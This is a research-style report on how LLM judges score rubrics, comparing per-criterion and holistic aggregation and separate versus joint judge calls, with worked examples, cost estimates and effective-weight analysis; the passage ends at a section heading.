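# Scoring a rubric item by item or as a whole: explicit and implicit aggregation by LLM judges

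## The two methods and the form between them

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's output. Researchers use such judges for answers that no program can check the way a test suite checks code, such as medical advice to a worried parent. They often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt must meet, so that the grade doesn't rest on a general impression. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers rubrics in evaluation, reinforcement learning and safety work, and defines them broadly as explicit sets of criteria that turn a complex judgment of quality into a standard people can act on.

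A criterion, also called an item, can be narrow. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item that requires the answer to name a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter. Its rubrics, which language models wrote from reference answers, average 7.5 items per question. The checklists in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical and other rubrics as training rewards, run to 20 or 30 items. Many rubrics also give each item a number or label to show how much it matters, and some items describe a mistake to avoid.

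Comparing two answers using a rubric requires reducing many small findings to one number, and there are two established ways to do this. Either the judge rules on each criterion and code combines the rulings by a fixed formula, or the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall score.

### Why the number matters in training

A benchmark uses the score to rank finished systems, while reinforcement learning uses it as the reward for a model still in training (the policy). Training changes the policy to raise the reward, so a flaw in the scoring affects what the model learns.

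Both *Rubrics as Rewards* (RaR) and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, 16 in RaR and 8 in the other study, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

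So the absolute level of the reward has no effect. A group scoring around 0.3 and a group scoring around 0.8 change the policy equally if the relative differences within them are the same. If every response in a group earns the same reward, those rewards don't change the policy. GRPO therefore requires a judge to rank a handful of answers to the same prompt correctly, with sensible gaps between their scores. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) goes further and rewards each response by its win rate against the others in its group, so only the order affects the reward.

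### Explicit aggregation

Gunjal and colleagues use the term explicit aggregation for the method in which the judge returns a verdict on each criterion and code computes the reward:

r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

Here x is the prompt and y the response. The verdict c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight puts the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria does not have a higher maximum reward than a prompt with seven. The verdicts could also be continuous, to allow partial credit.

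In this formula, flipping the verdict on criterion j changes the reward by w_j / Σ w_j, whatever else the response does. The weights therefore fix each item's importance before anyone sees a response. A response can also make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. This is called compensation, and it can become a serious problem once a policy learns to exploit it.

When a rubric has a single criterion of weight 1, checked by exact match against a known answer, the formula becomes the ordinary reward for math problems. Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a generalization of this setup, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

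In RaR, the model that writes the rubric labels each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the code maps those labels to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes mapping criterion types to fixed weights, as well as rubrics that specify the weights directly.

Penalties need their own scoring rule. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for rubric grading, allows negative weights. A response loses points if it makes the mistake an item names, only the positive weights go into the denominator, and the code clips the result to between 0 and 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses the same scheme. RaR instead gives a response credit for avoiding a pitfall.

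A plain weighted sum is the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), but the code can apply further rules. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), for instance, the code computes the weighted sum, then sets it to zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them. This is still explicit aggregation, because someone wrote the rule in advance and it applies to every response.

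### Implicit aggregation

In implicit aggregation the judge does the combining. Gunjal and colleagues write it as

r(x, y) = f(x, y, {(w_j, d_j)})

where d_j is the text of criterion j and f is the judge itself. The notation looks parallel to the first formula, but it says much less. The weights go in as part of the input, and nothing fixes what the judge does with them.

The short prompt printed in RaR for this method describes the judge as an expert evaluator and includes the user's prompt, the response and the list of rubric items. The judge must rate the response's overall quality from 1 to 10 according to how well it satisfies the rubric. The central instruction is "Consider all rubrics holistically when determining your score." The only further guidance is that a response that violates several items should score lower and one that satisfies them all should score higher. The judge returns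 a small JSON object containing one integer, which the training code rescales to the range from 0 to 1.

That prompt contains no request for reasons or for verdicts on individual items, and no rule for weighing a failed Essential item against two satisfied Important ones. The judge presumably still sees the labels as words, because the instructions for writing rubrics require every item to open with its category ("Essential Criteria: ..."). The judge determines how much weight the word "Essential" carries.

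Implicit aggregation also differs from asking a judge for a rating out of ten with no rubric. RaR includes that as a separate baseline, using nearly the same prompt without the list of items. An implicit judge gets the same information as an explicit one but returns a single overall score instead of a judgment on each item.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* gives an informal model of what f might be doing. It treats a holistic comparison of two responses as a weighted sum of their differences on each criterion, with weights that are implicit in the judge. If m is the criterion of interest, the gap between the responses is α_m Δ_m, the difference on m times its implicit weight, plus a remainder Z_m that covers everything else. A single holistic verdict reveals only the total. If the judge prefers one story to another, the verdict doesn't show whether originality decided it or whether coherence and style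 outweighed originality. A real judge may not behave like a weighted sum (it might treat one failure as fatal, for example), but a single verdict still wouldn't show which criteria decided it.

### Two choices inside one contrast

Explicit and implicit aggregation differ in how many criteria the judge sees in a call and in whether code or the judge combines the results. These two choices can be made independently.

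Explicit aggregation can use a separate call for each criterion, so that the judge sees only one item at a time. *Autorubric* does this, making N × M calls for M criteria and N judges. In joint itemized scoring, the judge reads the whole rubric in one call, as in implicit aggregation, but returns a verdict for each item. Code then adds up the verdicts, as in explicit aggregation.

| Design | Criteria the judge sees per call | What the judge returns | What combines the verdicts | Other names in the literature |
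|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | One | One verdict | Code | Isolation evaluation, per-criterion judgments |
| Joint itemized scoring | The whole rubric | One verdict per criterion | Code | Joint evaluation, whole-rubric judgments |
| Implicit aggregation | The whole rubric | One overall score | The judge | Holistic scoring |

The remaining combination, one criterion per call with the judge combining, is not a meaningful option because a judge given one criterion has nothing to combine. A call could also hold a few criteria, rather than one or all of them, with code still combining the results.

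Papers name these methods inconsistently. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) has the clearest terms: "isolation" for judging one criterion per call, and "joint" for judging all of them in a single call with a verdict on each. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses "holistic" when the judge reads the whole rubric but still returns one verdict per criterion. In RaR, "holistically" describes a judge that returns a single rating. A finding about holistic judging in one of the last two papers may therefore not apply to the other.

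*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adopts RaR's two terms and says that the standard method scores each criterion separately, but the judge's prompt in its appendix puts every criterion in a single call. The judge must assess the response "against every criterion independently" and return one true-or-false value for each. The explicit arm is therefore joint itemized scoring, and the judge may not follow the instruction to assess the criteria independently. In the implicit arm, the same judge reads the same checklist and returns one score from 1 to 10. The comparison is fairly clean because both arms show the judge the whole list and differ in the output they request.

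RaR is less clear on this point. It says the judge evaluates each criterion independently under explicit aggregation, but it prints no prompt for that method. If the judge saw one item at a time, then RaR's two methods differed both in how much of the rubric the judge saw at once and in what combined the criteria into a score.

Whether rubric items share a call also matters in practice. For a rubric of seven items and a GRPO group of 16 responses, separate calls require 112 judge requests per prompt, compared with 16 for either of the other designs. But Rao and Callison-Burch use separate calls by default because criteria read together can affect one another's verdicts, including through the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the verdicts on particular points.

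### One rubric, two answers

A medical example in RaR shows how much a single verdict can matter. The question is about a dose of bicarbonate, and the rubric has seven items: two Essential, three Important, one Optional and one Pitfall. With RaR's weights for the first three labels and an assumed, slightly heavier 0.9 for the Pitfall to make the comparison closer, the total is 2 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 5.3.

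In a hypothetical pair of responses, Response A calculates well, arrives at 780 mEq (milliequivalents, the unit for such doses) and recommends giving all of it. Response B recommends the safe dose of 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation. A ranking based on what would happen to the patient would put B first.

One Important item asks for a step-by-step calculation and has a clause about the adjusted dose. Response A shows the steps but never adjusts the dose. A lenient judge passes the item on the arithmetic alone, while a strict judge requires both parts. The results for each item are as follows.

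| Label | Weight | Items in the rubric | Met by A, lenient judge | Met by A, strict judge | Met by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Important | 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Optional | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Reward | | | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

A wins by 0.02 under the lenient reading of one ambiguous item, and B wins by 0.11 under the strict reading. Nothing else about the responses, the rubric or the weights changes, so the order depends on that reading alone.

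GRPO can magnify even a margin of 0.02 because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If A and B were the whole group, this would scale any gap to the same size, and the policy would learn to recommend 780 mEq as firmly as if A had won by a large margin. In a group of 16, the effect depends on how widely the other rewards are spread.

Splitting the ambiguous item into two items worth 0.35 each, one for the steps and one for the adjusted dose, would remove the need to guess what it meant. A would then score at most 2.35, and B would come out ahead. Giving A half credit on the original item would have the same effect on its score. The result also depends on the weights. Under the lenient reading, RaR's own Pitfall weight of 0.8 would widen A's lead to 0.04, and a weight of 1.0 would produce a tie.

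The Pitfall row depends on how the item is worded. In the published rubric, the item begins "Does not mention the risks" and has a weight of −1, but a footnote in the paper says that pitfalls are phrased positively, so that satisfying one adds to the score. The table follows the footnote, so B gets 0.9 for mentioning the risks. Treating the item as a penalty of 0.9, as *Autorubric* does, would change the rewards to 0.41 for a leniently judged A and 0.39 for B, but would not change their order. Mixing the two conventions, however, would reward the omission. A judge that read the item literally would mark it as met by the response that omits the risks, and if the code then applied a positive weight, A would score 0.68 and B 0.32.

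The stricter rule from *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* would not fix the comparison. Each response fails one of the two Essential items, so both would receive zero, and GRPO would not reinforce one over the other.

Joint itemized scoring uses the same table and the same sums, so only the verdicts could change. A judge that has just read the other items about a safe dose might more readily notice that A never adjusts its own dose, and so lean toward the strict reading. It might equally give A's careful arithmetic so much weight that it passes the item.

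An implicit judge instead receives each response in a separate call, along with all seven items, and gives it an integer score. RaR's guidance that more violations should mean a lower score does not favor B, because B fails four items, while A fails three on the lenient reading and four on the strict one. The labels do not favor either response, since each misses one Essential item. To rank B first, the judge has to treat recommending an unsafe dose as worse than leaving out the working, a distinction that the rubric's numbers do not contain.

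A capable judge may well do that. Suppose it gives A a 4 and B a 7 (both scores are invented for illustration). B now ranks above A, as it should, and the gap is much wider than any the weighted sum produced. The ambiguous item also no longer swings the result, because the judge never had to rule on it. But the judge returns only the two scores, so someone auditing the reward could not tell whether the difference came from the dose or from the judge's preference for B's shorter answer. Another judge could give A a 7 and B a 5 without breaking any instruction in the prompt.

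## One judge call per criterion or one for the whole rubric

Separate calls and joint itemized scoring can give different rewards only when their verdicts differ. In a joint call, the judge reads every item before it rules on any of them, and by the time it reaches the last item, it has already written its verdicts on the others.

This extra information could make a verdict worse, as Rao and Callison-Burch expect, or better. The experiments that graded the same work both ways mostly found little difference in accuracy, and the largest gap favored the joint call. They therefore give only weak support to *Autorubric*'s default of separate calls.

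### How one verdict can affect another

To define the halo effect exactly, let t_j be 1 if the response really meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and let c_j be the judge's verdict. A judge without a halo effect can still make mistakes, but its chance of passing item j depends only on t_j. With a halo effect,

P(c_j = 1 | t_j, q) ≠ P(c_j = 1 | t_j)

where q is the judge's overall impression of the response or its verdict on another item. (This assumes that a given failing is equally easy to spot in every response, which is a simplification.)

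Correlated verdicts alone don't show a halo effect, because the qualities themselves may be correlated. An answer that gets a dose right is probably more likely to mention the risks as well, in which case even a perfect judge would pass both items together more often than chance. To separate the two explanations, one has to compare answers that are the same on one item but differ on the other. Suppose 200 answers all fail to mention the risks, and half of them give the right dose. If the judge wrongly credits a warning in 30 of the 100 answers with the right dose but in only 10 of the 100 with the wrong one, the difference is a halo effect, because none of the answers contains a warning.

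This test needs reference labels without a halo effect, which are hard to get from people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and overall helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, a public dataset of human ratings of assistant replies. Correct replies do tend to be more helpful, but the raters may also have let one rating influence the other, and the correlation alone can't distinguish these effects. Rao and Callison-Burch avoid some of this problem in CHARM-100, a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. Some replies deliberately combine conflicting qualities, such as natural writing and false facts, so a judge that relies on general quality will get at least one wrong.

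A judge can also confuse criteria that sound alike. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated essay scoring (AES), uses a rubric with two such items. One rates from 0 to 3 whether the argument is coherent, consistent and free of contradictions. Another asks, yes or no, whether the answer contains coherent economic argumentation. An answer could be consistent and contain no economics, but a judge that sees both items might apply one standard to both. But seeing them together is also the best clue that they mean different things. A judge that sees only the second has to guess how much of it is about coherence and how much about economics. Avoiding confusion between criteria is therefore a weaker reason for separate calls than it first appears.

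Anchoring happens because a language model generates each token based on everything before it, including its own earlier verdicts. After failing a response on seven items in a row, a judge may be more likely to fail it on the eighth. The order of the items matters because the later an item comes, the more verdicts precede it. Shuffling the items between calls wouldn't remove the effect, but it would stop the same items from always being the most affected.

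*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites Stureborg and colleagues (2024) and Hu and colleagues (2024) for such effects in LLM judges, though both papers predate current judges by about two years.

Separate calls prevent the judge from anchoring on earlier verdicts and keep the wording of one item from influencing the verdict on another. They don't prevent a halo effect from the response itself, because the judge still reads the whole answer in each call. Even when the judge is asked only whether an answer mentions the risks, polished prose may bias the verdict upward, so errors on different items aren't necessarily independent.

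Whether errors are independent matters a great deal for a reward built from many verdicts. If M items have equal weights, each verdict's error has standard deviation σ, and any two errors correlate at ρ, then the error in the average has variance

σ² [1 + (M − 1)ρ] / M

With 30 items and independent errors, the mean error has a standard deviation of 0.18σ, because most of the errors cancel. With a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between errors, it is 0.57σ, about three times as large. The individual verdicts are equally accurate in both cases, so a comparison that reports only accuracy per verdict could miss a difference in the quality of the reward.

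### What a lone criterion leaves out

Rubric items often depend on one another, and a judge that sees only one item per call may count the same fault several times. A Java exercise in *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka et al., 2025) shows how this could happen. The student has to read a list of cricket players from a file, and the rubric gives one mark for each of nine steps. Step 1 is to create an empty list, step 7 is to add each player to the list, and step 9 is to return it.

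One student tried to create the list in a way that Java doesn't allow. The human graders took off the mark for step 1 and awarded the other eight. A judge that sees only step 7 of the rubric finds code that adds players to a list that was never properly created. It can't tell that another item already covers the mistake, so it might fail step 7, and step 9 for the same reason. The student would get 6 out of 9 for one wrong line. A judge that scores the whole rubric in one call could make the same error, but it has the information to avoid it.

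Pathak and colleagues then tested the two designs on 80 student submissions to a university exam in object-oriented programming, 20 from each of four score ranges. Two graders agreed on marks out of 35, with no partial credit on any step. The joint judge received the problem, the student's code and the full rubric, and returned a mark for each step. The other design used one call per step, with the same problem and code. A separate program added up the marks, since language models are unreliable at arithmetic. The researchers instructed the judge to ignore syntax errors and grade the logic.

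GPT-4o-mini's joint scores correlated with the human marks at 0.912, compared with 0.742 for separate calls, which apparently used the same model. On average, the joint scores were about 3 marks out of 35 too high, while the scores from separate calls were 11.5 marks too low. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the joint version correlated at 0.840 and was almost exactly as strict as the graders.

Pathak and colleagues attribute the gap to strictness, because a judge with only one step to consider tends to give zero unless the code meets it completely, and the human graders were fairly lenient. That explains the low marks but doesn't fully explain the low correlation. Taking the same number of marks off every student would leave the correlation unchanged, and it would also cancel out in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, so the strictness must have lowered some students' marks more than others'.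 Part of this could be a floor effect, because a student with 8 marks can't lose 11.5. Counting one fault several times could produce the same pattern, since the marks a student loses would depend on where the mistake falls in the rubric. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and it used 80 answers to one exam and a judge that is now old.

### The same judges, run both ways

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has the most direct comparison using current models. It is also by Rao and Callison-Burch and keeps *Autorubric*'s separate calls as its main setup. They ran three fast and fairly cheap judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 1,021 submissions from seven public benchmarks with human labels. Each judge gave 5,003 verdicts in separate calls, then another 5,003 on the same criteria and submissions in joint calls. Both modes used the same criterion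 wording, answer-option order and temperature, and both required the judge to explain every verdict.

LLM judges change some verdicts when rerun, so counting every difference between joint and per-criterion verdicts would exaggerate the effect of splitting the rubric into separate calls. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore repeated the joint calls for about a tenth of the submissions to measure this variation.

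| Judge | Verdicts that differed between separate and joint calls | Verdicts that differed when the joint call ran again | Extra disagreement due to mode, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 (6.1 to 12.7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 (0.7 to 6.4) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 (6.5 to 14.1) |

The last column compares the modes on the repeated submissions only, so it isn't exactly the difference between the other two columns. More than half of the disagreement is noise that a rerun would have produced anyway, but changing the mode adds some disagreement for every judge. Part of this increase could come from changes to the models, because the joint runs came eight days after the separate ones and the model names didn't specify a fixed version.

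On the whole, the gains and losses in accuracy from these changed verdicts canceled out. The study makes 27 comparisons of accuracy, one for each judge on each of nine test sets. The joint call did better in 13, worse in 11 and exactly the same in 3. Only two differences remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons. Both were on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, where the joint call raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. Without ELLIPSE, the joint call's overall effect was −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, and none of these was clearly different from zero.

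The test sets most like the rubrics used as rewards are the two with only yes-or-no criteria, RiceChem (chemistry exam answers) and HealthBench (health advice from chatbots). The joint call changed accuracy on these sets by between −0.9 and +2.2 points, and all six results met the study's standard for practical equality, a 90% interval within 5 points of zero. For comparison, in the *Autorubric* paper, showing a judge five graded examples raised its accuracy on the same chemistry task by 2.7 points, from 78.0% to 80.7%. That run used separate calls throughout, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of separate calls.

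The ELLIPSE results warrant some caution. Raters scored six traits on a five-level scale, and the judges rarely matched them. With separate calls, Luna agreed exactly on 14.1% of ratings and Gemini on 29.8%. All three judges were too harsh. In joint calls, Luna's average shortfall shrank from 1.28 levels to 1.05 and Gemini's from 0.77 to 0.67, which fits the finding by Pathak and colleagues that a judge grades more strictly when it sees one criterion at a time. DeepSeek instead became slightly harsher and gained nothing. To the extent that the gains come from generally higher scores, they would help a teacher who needs the right grade but would make no difference in GRPO.

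Luna's results also varied a lot by trait. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. A halo effect, in which a joint call pulls all the traits toward a common level, could cause this, but the study doesn't test for one. If the human raters' scores contain a halo effect, a judge with the same bias will look more accurate.

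The rubrics in these tests are also short, with about five criteria per submission on average and ten in the longest set. Interference could well be worse with 30 criteria.

The rubrics used by Baumartz and colleagues come somewhat closer to that length. They graded 631 German student responses with 15 open-weight models, using 6 or 7 criteria for each economics task and 12 to 20 for each medical one. With one type of prompt, the judge gave all its verdicts at once, while with another it received the criteria one by one in a continuing conversation that included its earlier verdicts. The judge can anchor on those earlier verdicts, unlike when each criterion gets a separate call.

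They measured whether a model could replace one human grader without lowering the agreement within the group. On the medical tasks, the one-by-one conversation appeared most often among the best setups, 37 times, compared with 24 for prompts that another model had optimized. In economics, where the rubrics were shorter, prompts that included the graders' training material came first, with 10 appearances to 9 for the conversation. This suggests that asking about one criterion at a time helps with long rubrics, even when the earlier verdicts stay visible. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from picking the best of hundreds of combinations of model and prompt, and the optimized prompts came first in a second statistical test.

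Baumartz and colleagues also tried prompts for a single criterion, but only for two criteria on one economics task. Agreement on coherence rose slightly above the previous best, and the prompts for counting arguments brought no improvement. They tried 37 prompts for coherence and only 8 for counting arguments, so coherence had more chances to get a high score by luck. In their discussion, they take the result as a sign that models benefit from seeing several criteria together. In their results section, they conclude more cautiously that the test can't decide between the two approaches, which seems right.

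### What the extra calls cost

A training run with 64 prompts per step, 8 responses per prompt and 300 steps produces 64 × 8 × 300 = 153,600 responses for the judge to grade. If each response has 30 criteria, judging each criterion in a separate call takes about 4.6 million calls, while either kind of whole-rubric judging takes one call per response, or 153,600.

Sending the calls in parallel reduces the waiting time, because 30 simultaneous calls take only about as long as the slowest one. It doesn't reduce the number of calls, and each training step in this example needs 15,360 separate calls or 512 joint ones. If a provider allowed 10 requests per second, a step would take 26 minutes with separate calls and under a minute with joint ones. However, a single failed joint call can lose several verdicts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, nine failed DeepSeek requests in separate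 mode left nine verdicts missing, while five failed joint requests left 24 missing.

The number of calls matters for cost mainly because each call has to include the response again. If the prompt and response together take P tokens and each of M criteria takes k tokens, the judge reads

separate calls: M(P + k)

joint call: P + Mk

With P = 3,000, M = 30 and k = 30, separate calls use 90,900 tokens and a joint call uses 3,900, a ratio of about 23. Over the whole run, separate calls use about 14 billion tokens and joint calls about 0.6 billion. The ratio approaches M as the response gets longer relative to the criteria. The formulas leave out the judge's general instructions, which add to P.

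Prefix caching can remove much of the cost difference. When a request opens with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses its earlier processing and charges less for that part. If the prompt and response come first and the criterion last, all 30 calls share that long opening. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, which is about what Luna's bill in the study implies, the total is equivalent to 12,600 full-price tokens instead of 90,900: 3,000 for the first call, 300 for each of the other 29, and 900 for the criteria. Calls sent at the same instant may miss the cache, though, because none of them has filled it yet.

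The order of the text in each request is therefore worth checking. In the study, each separate request put the criterion before the submission, so the cache covered the judge's fixed instructions but almost never the submission. Luna's provider still served 79.7% of the input from the cache because the instructions were long (about 1,600 tokens).

The measured difference in cost was much smaller than the input formulas suggest. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests, but they cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. Caching explains only part of this, since Luna's ratio would have been 2.36 without it and Gemini reported no cached tokens. The difference was smaller mainly because the judges reason and write an explanation for every criterion in either mode, and output made up 56% to 79% of the cost of separate calls. Luna's figures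 imply that an output token costs about six times as much as an input token.

Joint calls saved some output tokens, mostly on reasoning. Luna used about 100 reasoning tokens per verdict in separate calls and 50 in joint ones, while Gemini used about 600 and 390. Accuracy hardly changed, so much of the extra reasoning in separate calls seems to have done little to improve it.

The choice of judge can affect cost more than the number of calls does. All 5,003 verdicts cost $1.84 with Luna in separate calls and $11.52 with Gemini in joint calls. Luna was about as accurate as Gemini on the chemistry answers but roughly nine points worse on HealthBench, so the cheaper judge isn't always accurate enough.

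Decision models, the study's main subject, cost even less. Models such as TypeSafe's Jev read all the criteria in one request and return a probability for each permitted answer, with no reasoning or explanation. Jev produced the full set of verdicts for $0.063, a sixteenth of Luna's cost in joint calls. Compared with the three LLM judges in joint mode, Jev was significantly more accurate in 4 of 27 comparisons and less accurate in 3. Whether the criteria in one Jev request affect one another is still untested.

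Separate calls allow a saving that joint calls mostly give up. With separate calls, a cheap judge can rule on every item and a more expensive one can then rule again on only the uncertain items. With joint calls, a single uncertain item means paying for the whole rubric again. On one set of chatbot replies, the 38% of verdicts that went to the expensive judge came from 82% of the replies. On the chemistry answers, matching the best LLM judge this way cost 6.6% of that judge's price with separate calls and 57% with joint ones, although changes in the judges' accuracy also affect these figures.

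The table below gives the cost of grading one response in the example with 30 criteria, counted in uncached input tokens, with each output token counted as six. A bare verdict or score is assumed to take 10 tokens. The last two rows use Luna's average output per verdict, which is 173 tokens in separate calls and 114 in joint ones. Those rows are rough because Luna's averages come from much shorter rubrics.

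| What the judge writes | Separate calls | Joint itemized scoring | One holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only verdicts, or one score | 92,700 | 5,700 | 3,960 |
| Reasoning and explanations | 122,000 | 24,400 | Not measured |
| Reasoning and explanations, with the response cached | 43,700 | 24,400 | Not measured |

When the judge writes only verdicts, scoring each item in a separate call costs about 23 times as much as a holistic score, and 98% of the difference comes from making 30 calls instead of one. Scoring the items jointly in one call costs about 1.4 times as much as a holistic score, so a team can get fixed weights and a record of each verdict for little extra money. The extra cost is no longer small if the judge has to reason about and explain every item, because the output becomes the main expense of a joint call. In that case, separate calls with good caching cost less than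 twice as much as a joint call.

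## The weights a holistic judge supplies

A criterion's stated weight is the number or label the rubric gives it. Its effective weight is how much it moves the final score. A holistic judge returns only one number, so researchers have to estimate its effective weights from its behavior. Stated and effective weights also differ in explicit aggregation, but anyone with the verdicts on each criterion can calculate the difference.

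### Effective weights in a weighted sum

In a weighted sum, flipping an item's verdict always changes the reward by the same amount. But the item can affect how GRPO compares responses only if some responses pass it and others fail. Its influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its verdicts, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no item with pass rate p.

Suppose 95% of responses pass an Essential item of weight 1.0, and 50% pass an Important item of weight 0.7:

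Essential: 1.0 × √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.22

Important: 0.7 × √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.35

The Important item has more influence on the reward despite its lower stated weight. If these two items were the whole rubric and their verdicts were independent, it would account for 72% of the variance in the reward. When verdicts are correlated, an item that tends to pass along with the others gains influence. Its share of the variance is then Cov(w_j c_j, R) / Var(R), where R is the weighted sum.

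This isn't necessarily a fault. The one response in twenty that fails the Essential item still loses more than it would by failing the Important one. Effective weights also change during training, because they depend on the pass rate within the group. Once the policy passes an item every time, that item no longer separates the responses, and differences in reward come from the items that still do.

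The judge's errors also change the effective weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's reward gain, Δ_j, as its average score on responses that meet it minus its average score on responses that don't. The paper shows that the criterion's coefficient in the expected reward is w_j Δ_j, where w_j is its assigned weight. For yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is the judge's rate of correct passes minus its rate of false ones. If a judge passes 80% of the responses that meet an Essential item with weight 1.0 and 50% of those that don't, the coefficient is 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3. An Important item with weight 0.7 and rates of 95% and 5% gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, more than twice as much.

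Gains do vary this widely. With Mistral-7B as the judge, they averaged 0.71 for yes-or-no verdicts on one dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.37. When the researchers used the true labels to equalize the gains, the share of groups that the judge's continuous scores ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. For yes-or-no verdicts, the share rose or fell by less than a point, depending on the dataset. Part of the reason for the drop is that scaling up a criterion with a small gain also scales up its errors. A criterion that the judge grades badly should probably count for less than its stated weight, and a small gain happens to have that effect.

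### What the judge can add

For a holistic judge, even the effect of flipping one verdict is unknown. A rough model of its score for a response y is

s(y) = b + Σ β_j c_j + Σ γ_jk c_j c_k + u(y) + ε

where b is a constant and the β_j are the judge's own weights, which needn't match the stated ones. The γ_jk are interactions, in which the value of meeting one criterion depends on another. The term u(y) covers anything the judge responds to that isn't in the rubric, and ε is noise that would change on a rerun.

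Interactions let one failure reduce the credit a response earns for everything else. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might give 9 to an answer with a safe dose and a clear calculation, 7 to one with only the safe dose, 3 to one with only the calculation and 2 to one with neither. The calculation is worth two points when the dose is safe and one point when it isn't, so γ = 9 − 7 − 3 + 2 = 1. A plain weighted sum has no such term, although its designer can add a rule for a failure they foresee.

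*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested 26 LLM judges on essays from the Thai bar exam and found two that, given the same rubric, each let a single feature decide an essay's band. Mini put an essay in an upper band whenever its final answer was correct, however poor the reasoning. Nano put an essay in a fixed band whenever it left out the decisive citation, even if the final answer was correct. The study treats these as failures of judges below some level of capability, and most of the other judges converged on one reading of the rubric. But the human examiners were themselves divided between two legitimate readings, so even a capable judge has to choose one.

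As for u(y), Feuer et al. found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that LLM judges have strong implicit biases that put style ahead of factuality and safety. But a holistic judge can also make a useful correction by lowering a score for a real fault that no criterion names, as an editing experiment described later in this report showed.

### Estimating the weights by regression

The usual method is to collect a holistic score and a set of item verdicts for each of many responses, then regress the scores on the verdicts. The coefficients estimate the weights β_j. R², the share of the variance in the scores that the regression explains, measures how closely the holistic scores follow a weighted sum of the item verdicts.

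Rao and Callison-Burch applied this method to human graders. Their chemistry exam data contained each student's marks and the yes-or-no verdicts, but not how many points each criterion was worth. On three of the four questions, the fitted sum explained at least 98.5% of the variance in marks, and the weights clustered around 1 and 2 points, as the rubric's design would suggest. On the other question, it explained only 54.2%, but the weights still lay between 1 and 2.

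Most of that drop probably came from a few answers. The graders had given 13 students full marks, 9 points, for a correct response overall, but had marked every criterion as unmet. The fitted sum predicts zero for those students. If marks on the question had a standard deviation of about 2.8, 13 errors of 9 points among 298 answers would be enough to lower R² to 0.54. These errors wouldn't affect the weights, because the regression has no constant term and every verdict in those rows is zero. Rao and Callison-Burch also mention manual adjustments of one or two points to 51 answers, but their formula subtracts these before fitting. The graders may therefore have ignored the rubric for only 4% of the answers, rather than throughout, even though 46% of the variance is unexplained.

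Regression is harder to apply to rubrics written for a single prompt. With a GRPO group of 16 responses and a seven-item rubric, the regression must estimate eight numbers from 16 scores, and with 30 items the estimate is impossible. One alternative is to pool many prompts and regress the score on the share of Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall items that each response met, after subtracting each group's average. This gives an effective weight for each label but not for each item.

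Correlated verdicts are a more basic problem. If every response that gives a safe dose also mentions the risks, the data can't show which of the two the judge rewarded. When the correlation is high but not perfect, the weights can be estimated, but imprecisely. For five criteria with pairwise correlations of 0.93, each coefficient's standard error is about 3.4 times what it would be if the criteria were uncorrelated. The regression can still predict the total well, so a high R² doesn't guarantee that the individual weights are right.

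If the judge writes the item verdicts in the same reply as the overall score, each can influence the other. If the verdicts come from separate calls, they may reflect details that the judge missed when it gave the overall score.

### Estimating them by editing or removing

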